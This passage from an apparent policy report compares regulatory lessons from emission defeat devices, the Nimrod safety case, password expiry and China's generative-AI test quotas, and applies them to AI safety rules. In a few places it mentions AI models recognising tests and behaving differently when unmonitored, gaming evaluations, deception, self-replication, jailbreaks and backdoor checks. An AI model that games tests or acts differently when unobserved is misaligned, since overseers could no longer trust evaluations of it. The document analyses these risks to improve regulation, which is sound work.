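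The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taylor and colleagues tracked how efficient new scrubbers were, while Popp asked whether new patents changed how well scrubbers at actual plants performed. Suppliers may well have been able to build a 95% scrubber in the 1980s that few American plants had reason to buy. Both studies found that scrubbers improved under the older rules and that much of the improvement was in cost.

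A flexible rule such as emissions trading can also steer money away from a promising technology, just as a prescriptive one can. In the 1980s engineers developed cheaper "dry" scrubbers that removed 80–90% of the sulphur, partly because they expected Congress to require controls at old plants. Under the 1990 law's trading system, the cheapest strategy was usually to burn low-sulphur coal at most plants and install highly efficient wet scrubbers at a few, which left hardly any market for dry ones. Legal Planet's *Taking A Data-Driven Tour of Air Pollution Law* (2022) summarises a retrospective study of the Clean Air Act, which found that trading generally reduced pollution at a lower cost.

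Taylor and colleagues recommend that regulators set strict standards, let firms choose the technology, and review the standards periodically, perhaps every five years. If firms expect each review to tighten the standard as technology improves, they have a reason to keep inventing after they comply.

### The Porter hypothesis

Michael Porter, a business professor at Harvard, drew a much bolder conclusion from cases like these. In 1991, and in two articles with Claas van der Linde in 1995, he argued that well-designed environmental rules can make firms more competitive. Economists now distinguish three versions of this claim:

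- The weak version holds that environmental regulation stimulates some innovation, without claiming that firms or society gain overall.
- The narrow version holds that only certain types of regulation do so, mainly those that set a result and leave the method open.
- The strong version holds that the innovation saves or earns firms more than compliance costs them.

The strong version puzzles many economists, because companies should look for profitable inventions without a law forcing them to. Porter and van der Linde answered that real companies are wasteful and overlook opportunities, which a new rule can force them to notice. They also expected firms in countries with strict rules to gain a head start when other countries adopted similar ones.

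Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in 1995 that compliance costs far more than such innovation recovers. Porter's supporters could point to a well-known review that found environmental regulation did not seem to have harmed American manufacturers. Palmer and her co-authors offered a simpler explanation, that American firms faced no great disadvantage to begin with because compliance was a small part of most firms' costs and other rich countries had similar rules.

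Early statistical studies did not settle even the weak version. Taylor and colleagues describe two and criticise both. A 1997 study found no correlation between industries' spending on pollution control and their patents, but it assumed that regulated firms make all the inventions, when suppliers make many of them. A 1996 study found that patents followed spending by about two years, but its patent categories missed almost 94% of the sulphur-control patents that Taylor and colleagues had found. Studies of a single industry avoid some of these problems, but their findings may not apply to other industries.

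The car study supports the narrow version, since the rule set a required result and invention followed. It offers little support for the strong version, because American firms became more inventive than their foreign rivals only in the first years of the 1970 law, and more patents do not necessarily mean more profit. Lee and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies had paid for this research by cutting other research. This matters for the diversion argument because a rule could increase work on the method it rewards while reducing other safety work.

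An AI safety law could be worthwhile even if the strong version is false, because lawmakers could accept a rule that costs developers money if it makes models safer. The weak and narrow versions matter more because they contradict the claim that binding rules slow the search for better safeguards.

### Passing the test and polluting on the road

Even a performance-based rule needs someone to measure the result. American regulators tested cars and truck engines in a laboratory, where they followed a set pattern of speeds and loads. Manufacturers knew the pattern in advance, and once engines had computers, software could recognise it. (AI models can also recognise tests, without anyone programming them to.)

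Truck-engine makers exploited this first. In 1998 EPA accused seven companies of selling 1.3 million diesel engines with "defeat devices", software that let an engine pass the test and then turned down its emission controls on the highway. EPA said the engines emitted up to three times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Coglianese and Nash's *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* cites estimates that the excess came to more than a million tons and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The companies paid $83.4 million in penalties and agreed to spend more than $1 billion in all, according to EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement*.

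An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the companies, arguing that their engines met EPA's standards precisely under EPA's own test. That does not excuse software that switched off pollution controls, but it does show the rule's weakness, because the companies had optimised for the test rather than for the cleaner air EPA wanted.

EPA responded with *Control of Emissions of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2005), which required manufacturers to use portable equipment to measure emissions from trucks on the road, starting with 2007 models. The programme covered heavy-duty diesels but not passenger cars. The first cars with defeat devices that Volkswagen sold in the United States were 2009 models.

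Outsiders found the problem by testing cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, attached portable equipment to three diesel cars and drove them in varied conditions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, paid for the work. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

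EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in about 590,000 cars in the United States detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emission controls only during them. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. EPA publicly accused Volkswagen in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would start screening cars for defeat devices. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of much larger settlements. Those penalties come to about $7,300 per car, compared with about $64 per engine in the truck case.

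In *The Law of the Test* (2017), a full study of the truck case, Coglianese and Nash argue that EPA could readily have anticipated the Volkswagen scandal. Many regulators and scholars had endorsed performance-based rules with little evidence of how they work in practice. Coglianese and Nash conclude that these rules leave firms free to invent better ways to pass the test as well as cleaner engines. In their view, such a rule can only be as effective as its test, and regulators have to keep looking for evasion as long as the rule is in force.

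The study covers one industry, and the car rules of the 1970s show that laboratory tests can work for years. Those tests stayed useful longer when cars had no computer that could detect whether they were in a laboratory. EPA's test lost its value because engines changed, though the emission limit still made sense.

### Europe takes the test onto the road

Europe had a larger version of the same problem. Diesel cars that met the limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the laboratory averaged 700 to 800 on the road, according to the European Commission's *Clean Mobility*. A European Parliament inquiry blamed both weak test procedures and weak enforcement.

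European officials knew about the gap long before the scandal. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, says the Commission had been working on stricter tests based on real driving since 2007, and a formal working group followed in 2011. New models did not have to pass a road test until September 2017. The emission limit had left manufacturers free to choose their technology, but the test used to enforce it was as slow to change as any prescriptive rule.

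Negotiators also loosened the road test before it took effect. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit in the first stage. The ICCT's *The European Real-Driving Emissions Regulation* records that this multiple had started at 1.6 and that the one for the final stage had risen from 1.2 to 1.5. The ICCT pointed out that some diesel cars already had low emissions on the road, so the technology was not the obstacle.

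Even the loosened rule, with its realistic road test, protected people better than the stricter limit had with a poor test. It let a car emit 2.1 times the limit, or 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxide per kilometre, but that was less than a quarter of what the average diesel had emitted while officially meeting the limit of 80. The Joint Research Centre found that cars approved under the road test emit substantially less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones.

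The European Union also strengthened enforcement. According to the European Court of Auditors, the Commission can now test vehicles itself, withdraw approvals and impose penalties. Member states must check cars already on the road.

### The conditions for forcing technology, and which of them AI safety has

The 1970 car rule worked because regulators could measure the result, manufacturers expected to pay for failure, and a solution was achievable. AI safety meets these conditions for only some dangers.

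The car rules limited the weight of gas emitted per mile, which any properly equipped laboratory could check. The closest AI equivalent is resistance to misuse. A regulator could hire skilled attackers and record how often they get dangerous instructions past a developer's filters and how long it takes them. Anthropic has compared human and automated attackers on its own filters in roughly this way. To avoid repeating the diesel mistake, the regulator would have to keep changing the attacks and also check systems in ordinary use. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether a powerful model would behave safely when its inputs suggest that no one is monitoring it. A numerical limit on unsafe behavior of that kind would mostly reward models, or developers, for doing well on the test.

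Lawmakers can write a penalty for AI developers as easily as they did for carmakers, but it is harder to make the penalty credible. Congress postponed its car deadlines by about five years, partly because nobody wanted to close the factories. A government that regards its leading AI companies as vital to the economy or national security would face similar pressure to delay. Firms also have to believe that the next government will enforce the rule. Cooke (2026), writing for an advocacy group in *Diesel Emission Controls Work…Which Is Why They Are Under Attack*, says that EPA is now attacking the technology behind cleaner trucks, just as stricter limits are about to take effect.

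The hardest condition to judge in advance is whether a solution is within reach, and the firms that know most about this have a reason to be pessimistic in public. Carmakers said the 1970 limits might stop production, but Lee and colleagues think the industry may have developed three-way catalysts by the mid-1970s, well before the final deadline. EPA learned enough to question such claims by holding hearings and doing its own technical assessments, and an AI regulator would need the same ability. Filters against misuse have improved quickly since 2023, so it seems reasonable to require considerably stronger ones within a few years. Given RAND's doubts, a deadline alone would probably not secure model weights against the most capable states.

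Delay would also do more harm with AI than it did with cars. While Congress waited, people breathed dirtier air, but each new car was about as dangerous as the last. A five-year postponement of an AI safeguard could let through several generations of more capable models. A technology-forcing rule for AI would therefore need interim limits that apply from the start, as EPA's did in 1975. It would also need to specify in advance what developers may release if the better safeguard is not ready.

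## Box-ticking: the Nimrod safety case and password expiry rules

One of the worst known examples of box-ticking, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft, was produced under a flexible duty. Opponents of prescriptive AI rules say that such rules teach companies to tick boxes, and the Kemeny Commission made much the same complaint about nuclear power. If detailed wording is the cause, people who work under a flexible duty should tick boxes less. The rule that people must change their passwords every 90 days is a useful comparison because it is very detailed.

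### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The Nimrod was a military patrol aircraft based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. From September 2002, British regulations required safety cases for military aircraft. The people writing them had to identify hazards that could destroy the aircraft, assess each one and reduce it before it caused an accident. This duty was management-based because it required an analysis but left the writers to work out what was dangerous.

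Engineers added hot-air ducts to the Nimrod in about 1969 and 1979, and a permanent mid-air refuelling system in about 1989. Together, these changes left pipes at 400 degrees where leaking fuel could reach them.

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* summarises the 2009 review by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's inquiry, and explains how the safety case was produced. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases. A project team at the Ministry of Defence did the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the hazard of a fire around the hot ducts.

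At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job, and it deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. The team later classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst in another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

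On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed and reached a hot duct. The fire started in a compartment that the crew could not get to and that had no fire suppression system. The safety case had not dealt with the missing suppression system.

Haddon-Cave concluded that competent writers would have found the fire risk, that someone would have dealt with it, and that XV230 would have survived. It is convincing that they would have found the risk, but less certain that anyone would have dealt with it, because the ministry was short of money. *The Nimrod Review* describes how the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years and had come to put financial targets ahead of airworthiness. An honest safety case would have confronted the ministry with an unwelcome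 expense, but it would also have made the risk much harder to ignore.

The people involved mostly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a formality. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave said the work cost several hundred thousand pounds. He also said that nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the document, that very few people there knew it existed, and that officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

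He found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, the work was often what he called "archaeology", which Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains as digging out old design records when the aircraft needed fresh analysis.

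Haddon-Cave did not recommend replacing the flexible duty with detailed rules, and in 2017 he still called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the ministry and the armed services to write them, with a major role for the people who flew and repaired the aircraft. He also wanted to make them much shorter and to rename them "risk cases" so that the writers would not start by assuming that the aircraft was safe. In December 2009, less than two months after the review came out, he said that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

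A prescriptive rule might have done better on this hazard. If regulations had required fire suppression wherever fuel could meet a hot pipe, an inspector could have found the fault with a torch. But whoever wrote the rule would have had to foresee the hazard, and owners of old equipment often win exemptions, as American nuclear plants did from fire rules.

### A new password every 90 days

Bill Burr, a manager at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the American government, wrote an appendix on passwords for Burr, Dodson and Polk's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (2004). Reilly's *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (2017) credits the appendix with the advice to mix letters, numbers and special characters and to change passwords every 90 days. Private companies had no duty to follow NIST, but a great many did.

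Password expiry was already in use in the 1980s and was not Burr's invention. It made some sense then, because an attacker with a slow computer might need months to crack a password, and by then it could have expired. Expiry would also eventually lock out a thief nobody had noticed.

The advice rested on very little evidence. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr looked for data on how people choose passwords, found none, and was under pressure to finish. The 2006 edition of NIST's *Electronic Authentication Guideline* acknowledged that the agency knew little about the passwords people choose under particular rules, because system administrators were reluctant to share those passwords.

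Six years after the guideline came out, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied old accounts from their own university, the University of North Carolina, which made everyone choose a new password every three months. In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, they asked how much a password change would hinder an attacker who already had the old one.

The researchers expected people to make small, regular edits, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". They listed hundreds of possible edits and wrote a program that tried them singly and in combination, starting with those most likely to work. To avoid overstating the program's success rate, they chose the order using four-fifths of the accounts and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this for each fifth.

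| Attack on the new password, starting from an old one | Accounts broken |
|---|---|
| Unlimited guesses on the attacker's own computer, under 3 seconds on average | 41% |
| The same, where the user had made such edits before | 63% |
| At most 10 guesses at a login page | 18% |
| At most 5 guesses at a login page | 13% |

The 41% is somewhat high as an estimate for the whole university. The test covered only 7,752 of the 10,374 accounts in the data, those for which the researchers had already cracked a usable old password. Even if the program had failed on every excluded account, it would still have broken about 31% of the total.

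Expiry did stop the program in more than half of the accounts, so it had some value against an attacker who wanted lasting access, but none against one who did all the damage on the first day. Zhang and colleagues had no accounts without expiry for comparison, so they could not test the common suspicion that people forced to change passwords often choose weaker ones to begin with. They suggested dropping expiry and asking people for one much stronger password instead.

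NIST reversed its advice in June 2017, seven years after the study. Burr, by then retired, said, "Much of what I did I now regret". Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers, noted that the new text largely followed British government guidance from 2015.

The 2017 text said that organisations "should not" require regular password changes, which in NIST's vocabulary discourages the practice without prohibiting it. The current version, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), prohibits this with "shall not". Organisations that follow it must still force a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen a password. They must also check new passwords against a list of common ones and require at least 15 characters if the password is the only protection.

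The new text is as prescriptive as the old advice, arguably more so, but it is better because researchers had since tested the old method.

### Why companies kept the old rule

When NIST reversed its advice on password expiry, it could not change the rules of other organisations that had adopted the practice. The payment-card industry's security standard, which shops and payment processors must meet to handle cards, required a new password at least every 90 days. The version with this rule remained valid until March 2024, nearly seven years after NIST's reversal. Its replacement, published in 2022, still requires the 90-day change for accounts protected only by a password, unless the company continuously analyses the account's security.

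Corporate audits had a similar effect by turning a broad legal duty into a specific test of password settings. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed American companies to assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and outside auditors check many of those assessments. The act doesn't mention password expiry, but auditors have to establish that only the right people can get into the accounting system, and they commonly used password settings as evidence.

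In 2019, Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended security settings for Windows. It observed that audited organisations often care more about how many of their settings differ from the recommendations than about real security. A company with much better protections could be marked down for letting its passwords last a year, and might then return to a shorter period to satisfy the auditor.

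Changing passwords took a modest amount of time. If 10,000 employees each spend five minutes on a new password four times a year, they lose about 3,300 hours, or roughly what two people work in a year. False assurance probably did more harm, because a company that passed its audit because its passwords expired had less reason to look for stolen ones.

An AI test could spread in the same way. If a regulator names a test, insurers, government buyers and large customers may copy it into their contracts, where the regulator cannot amend it.

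### How box-ticking happens

Box-ticking usually starts with what an auditor can check. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often cannot judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's system for controlling the work. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. A password setting is easy to check because it is a single number on a screen. A quota of test questions, such as the one China sets for AI services, is also easy to count.

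Written arguments are harder to check, but an auditor can still confirm that the document exists and has the right signatures. An inquiry into a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had found this kind of auditing of railway safety cases years before the Nimrod fire. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector's evidence that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The inspector suspected that some auditors lacked the skill to ask.

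Managers then adapt to how others judge them. In the early 2000s, superiors at the Ministry of Defence could see whether a team had met its savings target and completed its safety case, but they could not easily tell whether the analysis was any good. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described the general problem in 1991. When two tasks compete for someone's time and an employer can measure only one, a strong reward for that task draws effort away from the other, so the employer sometimes does better with a weaker reward.

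Staff spend their time on what managers prioritise, and that time is hard to redirect later. In a 2018 article, workplace safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues used the term "safety clutter" for procedures, forms and meetings that persist in the name of safety but do nothing to improve it. They argued that organisations find it much easier to add such activities than to remove them. A manager who drops a useless form may have to explain that decision after an accident, even if the form would not have prevented it.

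Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) gives the best support for blaming detailed rules. They argued that when inspectors enforce every rule literally, however trivial the violation, managers become resentful, do the minimum and stop volunteering information, including about dangers that no rule covers. But Bardach and Kagan blamed the style of enforcement as well as the rules themselves. They thought a good inspector ignores trivial violations in return for action on serious ones.

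These works explain box-ticking well but do not measure how many accidents it causes. The two cases here cannot be used to estimate that either, because both are famous for having gone wrong. They do show that box-ticking can arise under both prescriptive and goal-based rules.

| | Nimrod safety case | Password expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Style of rule | Management-based | Prescriptive |
| What the checkers looked at | Whether the work appeared complete | Whether passwords expired on time |
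| What they missed | An open fire hazard | New passwords that were easy to guess from old ones |
| What exposed the fault | The loss of an aircraft and 14 lives | A study of old university accounts |
| What followed | A new approach to safety cases, accepted in 2009 | NIST advice against it in 2017 and a ban in 2025 |

The detailed rule had one advantage: so many organisations followed it that three researchers with data from one university could test it for everyone. Each safety case is different, so finding a bad one doesn't show whether the next is sound. But the detailed rule also spread one mistake across all those organisations, while the flawed Nimrod safety case put one fleet at risk.

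### Evidence that required planning can work

Planning requirements have a better record than the Nimrod case suggests. The best evidence comes from a 2007 study by the economist Lori Bennear, which reported that pollution fell in states with planning laws. Fourteen American states adopted such laws for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Factories had to review their processes and write plans for using or releasing less, but they generally had no duty to carry out the plans.

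Bennear compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws, before and after the laws took effect. Releases fell by roughly 30% more at the factories that had to plan. The effect lasted about six years and then faded.

An effect of that size is impressive for a law that mostly required thinking and writing. Managers had presumably overlooked cheap ways to cut waste and found them once they had to look. The effect may have faded because factories used up the cheap improvements, which would be a success. It may also have faded because the plans became routine, which would mean that planning turns into box-ticking over time.

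Factories reported their own releases and small quantities did not count, so some of the fall may have come from changes in reporting rather than lower releases. But each factory published an annual figure that neighbours and regulators could compare with its plans. The Nimrod team had no such figure, and an aircraft with an uncorrected fire hazard looks the same as a safe one until it catches fire.

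Frontier AI developers could publish comparable figures for some lesser dangers, such as successful jailbreaks or leaks of private data, but not for averted catastrophes.

### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety frameworks, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published sample arguments. One is meant to show that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, and another that a developer's controls would contain a model that tried to do harm.

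In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare AI safety cases with those in older industries and find that many begin too late. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, with testing as one step among many. AI safety cases tend to start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers found nothing badly wrong. A proper case, they argue, would begin before training, cover choices such as what to leave out of the training data, and continue until the developer retires the model.

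This is close to Haddon-Cave's complaint about archaeology. The comparison with engines has limits, though. An engineer can explain why a turbine blade of a certain thickness will survive hitting a bird, but nobody can yet trace an AI model's behaviour back to its developers' choices of data and training method with similar confidence. A safety case that starts early would record better decisions, but for now it would still depend heavily on tests of the finished model.

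Feakins and colleagues also object to a proposal by other researchers to turn successful safety arguments into hard standards. They say safety cases exist to keep the argument specific to each system, and fixed standards defeat this purpose. They have a point, since a standard argument is easy to copy without thinking. But the proposal would give a regulator with few experts something it could check. Both sides are choosing between the risks in the table above.

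Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases harm people's reasoning, because a team that has to conclude "this model is safe" will tend to look for support for that conclusion. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is meant to gather evidence about risk, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to "paper safety", which merely confirms a decision. The Nimrod review supports both sides, because Haddon-Cave found the bias that Greenblatt fears and still thought the method worth keeping.

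One remedy would be to have a second team write the case that the model is dangerous. Some AI researchers have suggested reviewing such "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases and the Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea. That history is a weak objection, because a second team that gains from finding faults would counter the assumption that the system is "safe anyway", whatever the document is called.

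Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified safety cases with theory and plausible, common-sense arguments. This admission comes from within the field, since Habli is also one of the three who want AI developers to use safety cases properly. Long use in nuclear power and aviation shows that engineers find safety cases workable, but not how many accidents they have prevented.

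A regulator therefore needs some way to tell whether a developer uses its safety case to make decisions. The failures in the Nimrod case suggest what to look for:

- **A changed decision.** The developer can point to a release that it delayed or restricted, or a training run that it altered, because of the safety case. If every case a company has ever written ended in approval on the planned date, the cases probably did not matter.
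- **Open hazards that block approval.** The document lists what the writers could not resolve, and a named senior person has accepted each item in writing. BAE Systems' 40% would then have been on the first page.
- **Staff who know it.** The engineers who train and monitor the model can say which assumption in the case is weakest.
- **Revision after surprises.** When a model does something the case said was unlikely, the developer reopens the argument. The duct that burst in 2004 should have had that effect.
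- **A result that would prove it wrong.** The writers state in advance which test score or incident would make them withdraw the case.

A company could fake some of these signs. It might delay a release by a week for show, or list only trivial open hazards. The regulator could make faking harder by testing the reviewers, as airports test baggage screeners by sending dummy weapons through the scanner. It could give reviewers a safety case with a serious flaw planted in it, such as a missing hazard or a test result that does not support the claim. It could then audit the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch, which would expose reviewers who, like QinetiQ's, had not opened the reports.

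## China's numerical tests for generative AI services

Since early 2024, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to deal with an official test that consists largely of numerical requirements. They set how many forbidden words the company must list, how many questions it must put to the model and what share of the answers must be acceptable. Probably no AI rule in use is closer to the kind of law that opponents of prescriptive regulation describe. But the test mainly covers what a model says, and political content comes first on its list of risks.

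### How a voluntary standard became hard to avoid

The legal basis is the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other agencies in July 2023. As Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights, deals fairly in business and is adequately transparent and reliable. These principles are broad, but Article 17 also requires a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits most public chatbots.

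The Measures did not specify how to carry out the assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, circulated a draft method in October 2023 and published the final version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), on 29 February 2024. Companies were to assess themselves by this method and submit the report when they filed. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, a commentary written at the time, noted that the document had no legal force and was not a national standard. But it was the only official text that explained the assessment in any detail, and regulators used it too, so a company that ignored it would have had to satisfy them in some other way.

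The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then published a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it is formally voluntary. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so it gains force in the same way as its predecessor. By 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026), 1,245 services had completed the filing. Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use a model someone else had filed.

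TC260 took about four months to turn its draft into a final text, compared with an average of 39 months at OSHA, so slow drafting, which causes much of the harm in the earlier model of outdated rules, was not the problem here. The companies the text would apply to also helped write it. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei units are among the drafters of both documents, and DeepSeek is among the drafters of the second.

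### An assessment step by step

The tests are based on a list of 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", from inciting subversion to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice.

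Under the 2024 document, an assessment goes roughly like this:

1. **Training data.** The company checks each source before and after collecting from it, and drops the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then check at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, of which at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and there the figure is 98%.
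2. **Keywords.** The company compiles at least 10,000 of them, including 200 for each of the eight political and public-order risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination. It updates the list every week.
3. **Test questions.** It writes at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more on each of those 17 risks and 20 or more on each of the other 14. It updates these every month.
4. **Answers.** It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and people judge whether the answers contain any of the 31 risks. At least 90% must be free of them. The company repeats the check with keywords and again with a classifier, and the model has to reach 90% each time.
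5. **Refusals.** It writes two more sets of at least 500 questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. From samples of at least 300 each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

The 5% limit is sensible because a model that refused everything would produce no subversive or discriminatory answers, and so would do well on a test of harmful content alone. The questions that a model should answer have to cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", subjects that a nervous developer would be tempted to block altogether.

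A sample of 1,000 is also large enough to limit the effect of chance on the result. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers is 88% would pass only about 3% of the time, and one at 92% about 99% of the time.

A bigger weakness is that neither text sets a pass mark for individual risks, so good results on some risks can hide failures on others. Suppose a company writes exactly 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 50 about promoting terrorism. A model that gets all 50 wrong and everything else right scores 97.5%. If it instead failed every question on three of the 17 main risks, with 50 questions each, it could still expect 92.5%. The refusal test has the same weakness. A model that answered all 20 forbidden questions on one subject could still refuse 96% of a 500-question set.

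The company also writes its own questions, and neither document specifies how hard they should be. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 30% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones. If half the questions are hard, 84.5% of its answers are acceptable and it fails. If only 30% are hard, it scores 90.3% and passes. German banks had the same kind of freedom when they estimated their borrowers' risk of default, and they used it in their own favour. Regulators and outside assessors can also use the standard and could ask harder questions, but the text doesn't require them to.

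Both documents define model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, so a developer with an excellent filter on its answers gets no credit for the filter in the 90% test. This is a mild case of blocking, given how much companies like Anthropic have come to rely on classifiers. There is a good reason to test the model without its filter, though, because Chinese developers release the weights of many of their models, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out.

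### What changed between the two texts

The national standard repeats most of the numbers, but it gives many of them a different status.

| Provision | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| 90% acceptable answers | Required | Required, in the main text |
| Refusal rates of 95% and 5% | Required | Same figures, in an appendix "for reference" |
| Training data rates of 96% and 98% | Required, for the data as a whole | Same figures for each type of data (text, images and so on), in the appendix |
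| Size and updating of keyword list and question sets | Mostly recommended | Same figures, in the appendix |
| List of 31 risks | Binding appendix | Appendix "for reference" |
| Suspending users | After three violations in a row or five in a day | After a number that the provider chooses and announces |
| Backdoors (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) | No specific check | Regular checks |
| Models running on a user's own device | No specific rules | Content reviews, safety logs and updates |
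| Building on another company's unfiled model | Barred | No clause |
| Security of the supply of chips and software | Company must assess it | No clause |
| Different measures with the same effect | Company may explain and prove them | No clause |
| Deception, self-replication, malware and weapons | General warning | No mention |

Moving the quotas to an appendix only partly loosened the rules. Most of the 2024 figures for keywords and question sets were already recommendations, and TC260 specified that missing one did not affect the overall verdict. The refusal and training data rates did lose formal standing. But under the appendix to the 2025 standard, an assessor should find a model's output non-compliant if it misses any of the expected results, which include the 95% and 5% figures. An assessor who follows the appendix will apply the old numbers, and a company in a hurry to launch has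 little reason to argue for others.

The 2025 text dropped the equivalence clause, which had never worked very well. Under the 2024 document, a company could use a different measure if it proved that the measure was just as safe. It still had to mark the provision "does not conform", and if the provision was binding, the overall result could be no better than "partially met". A company with a better method would have received a worse mark than one that used the standard method. The 2025 text still leaves some room for other methods, since it presents several techniques as examples and a reference appendix is presumably open to alternatives. But it no longer gives developers a written procedure for getting a new method accepted.

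The rule on suspending users moved in the other direction, from prescriptive to management-based. The earlier wording set a fixed limit of five violations a day, whether the account belonged to a busy office or a teenager. The new wording requires the provider to set a limit, publish it and enforce it. The drafters also merged the separate keyword and classifier checks on answers into one technical check, so a company no longer has to pass a test based on keywords alone.

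Geopolitechs noted that TC260 carried the quotas for keywords and test questions over unchanged from its October 2023 draft to the 2024 document, so they are now three years old. The weekly and monthly updates keep the keywords and questions themselves more current. A developer can add new slang or jailbreaks, and a model is less likely to have memorised the questions. This duty to update protects against stale tests better than anything in the American nuclear rules, but it doesn't change the form of the test, which is poorly suited to some newer dangers.

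### Dangers without a test

In a 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and the possible use of models to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document set no tests for these risks, so a company could meet every numerical requirement in it without asking its model any questions about pathogens.

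The 2025 standard drops the passage, but the Chinese authorities have not lost interest in the subject. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 and updated a year later, deals with weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Zhang and colleagues describe the framework as non-binding guidance, so the document that covers the worst dangers has the least force. They judge that China's existing measures mostly address harmful content and security, and they want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and a safety framework from each frontier developer.

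They also argue that the numerical thresholds in the 2025 standard show that regulators are willing to set standards based on capability. That reading is generous, because the thresholds measure how often a model says something it shouldn't, not what it would enable a determined person to do. Refusal rates tell us something about misuse risk, since a model that refuses a question about nerve agents is safer than one that answers it. But a company may fill its refusal set with questions about politics and discrimination, and a model's answer to a plain question is weak evidence of how it would respond to a skilled attacker.

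Zhang and colleagues report that in November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, published an evaluation of 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. It rated two of them high-risk. The institute looked partly at how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code, which the national standard doesn't measure. Its results cover only one kind of misuse, and they don't show whether the standard made these models better or worse.

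### What developers do beyond the standard

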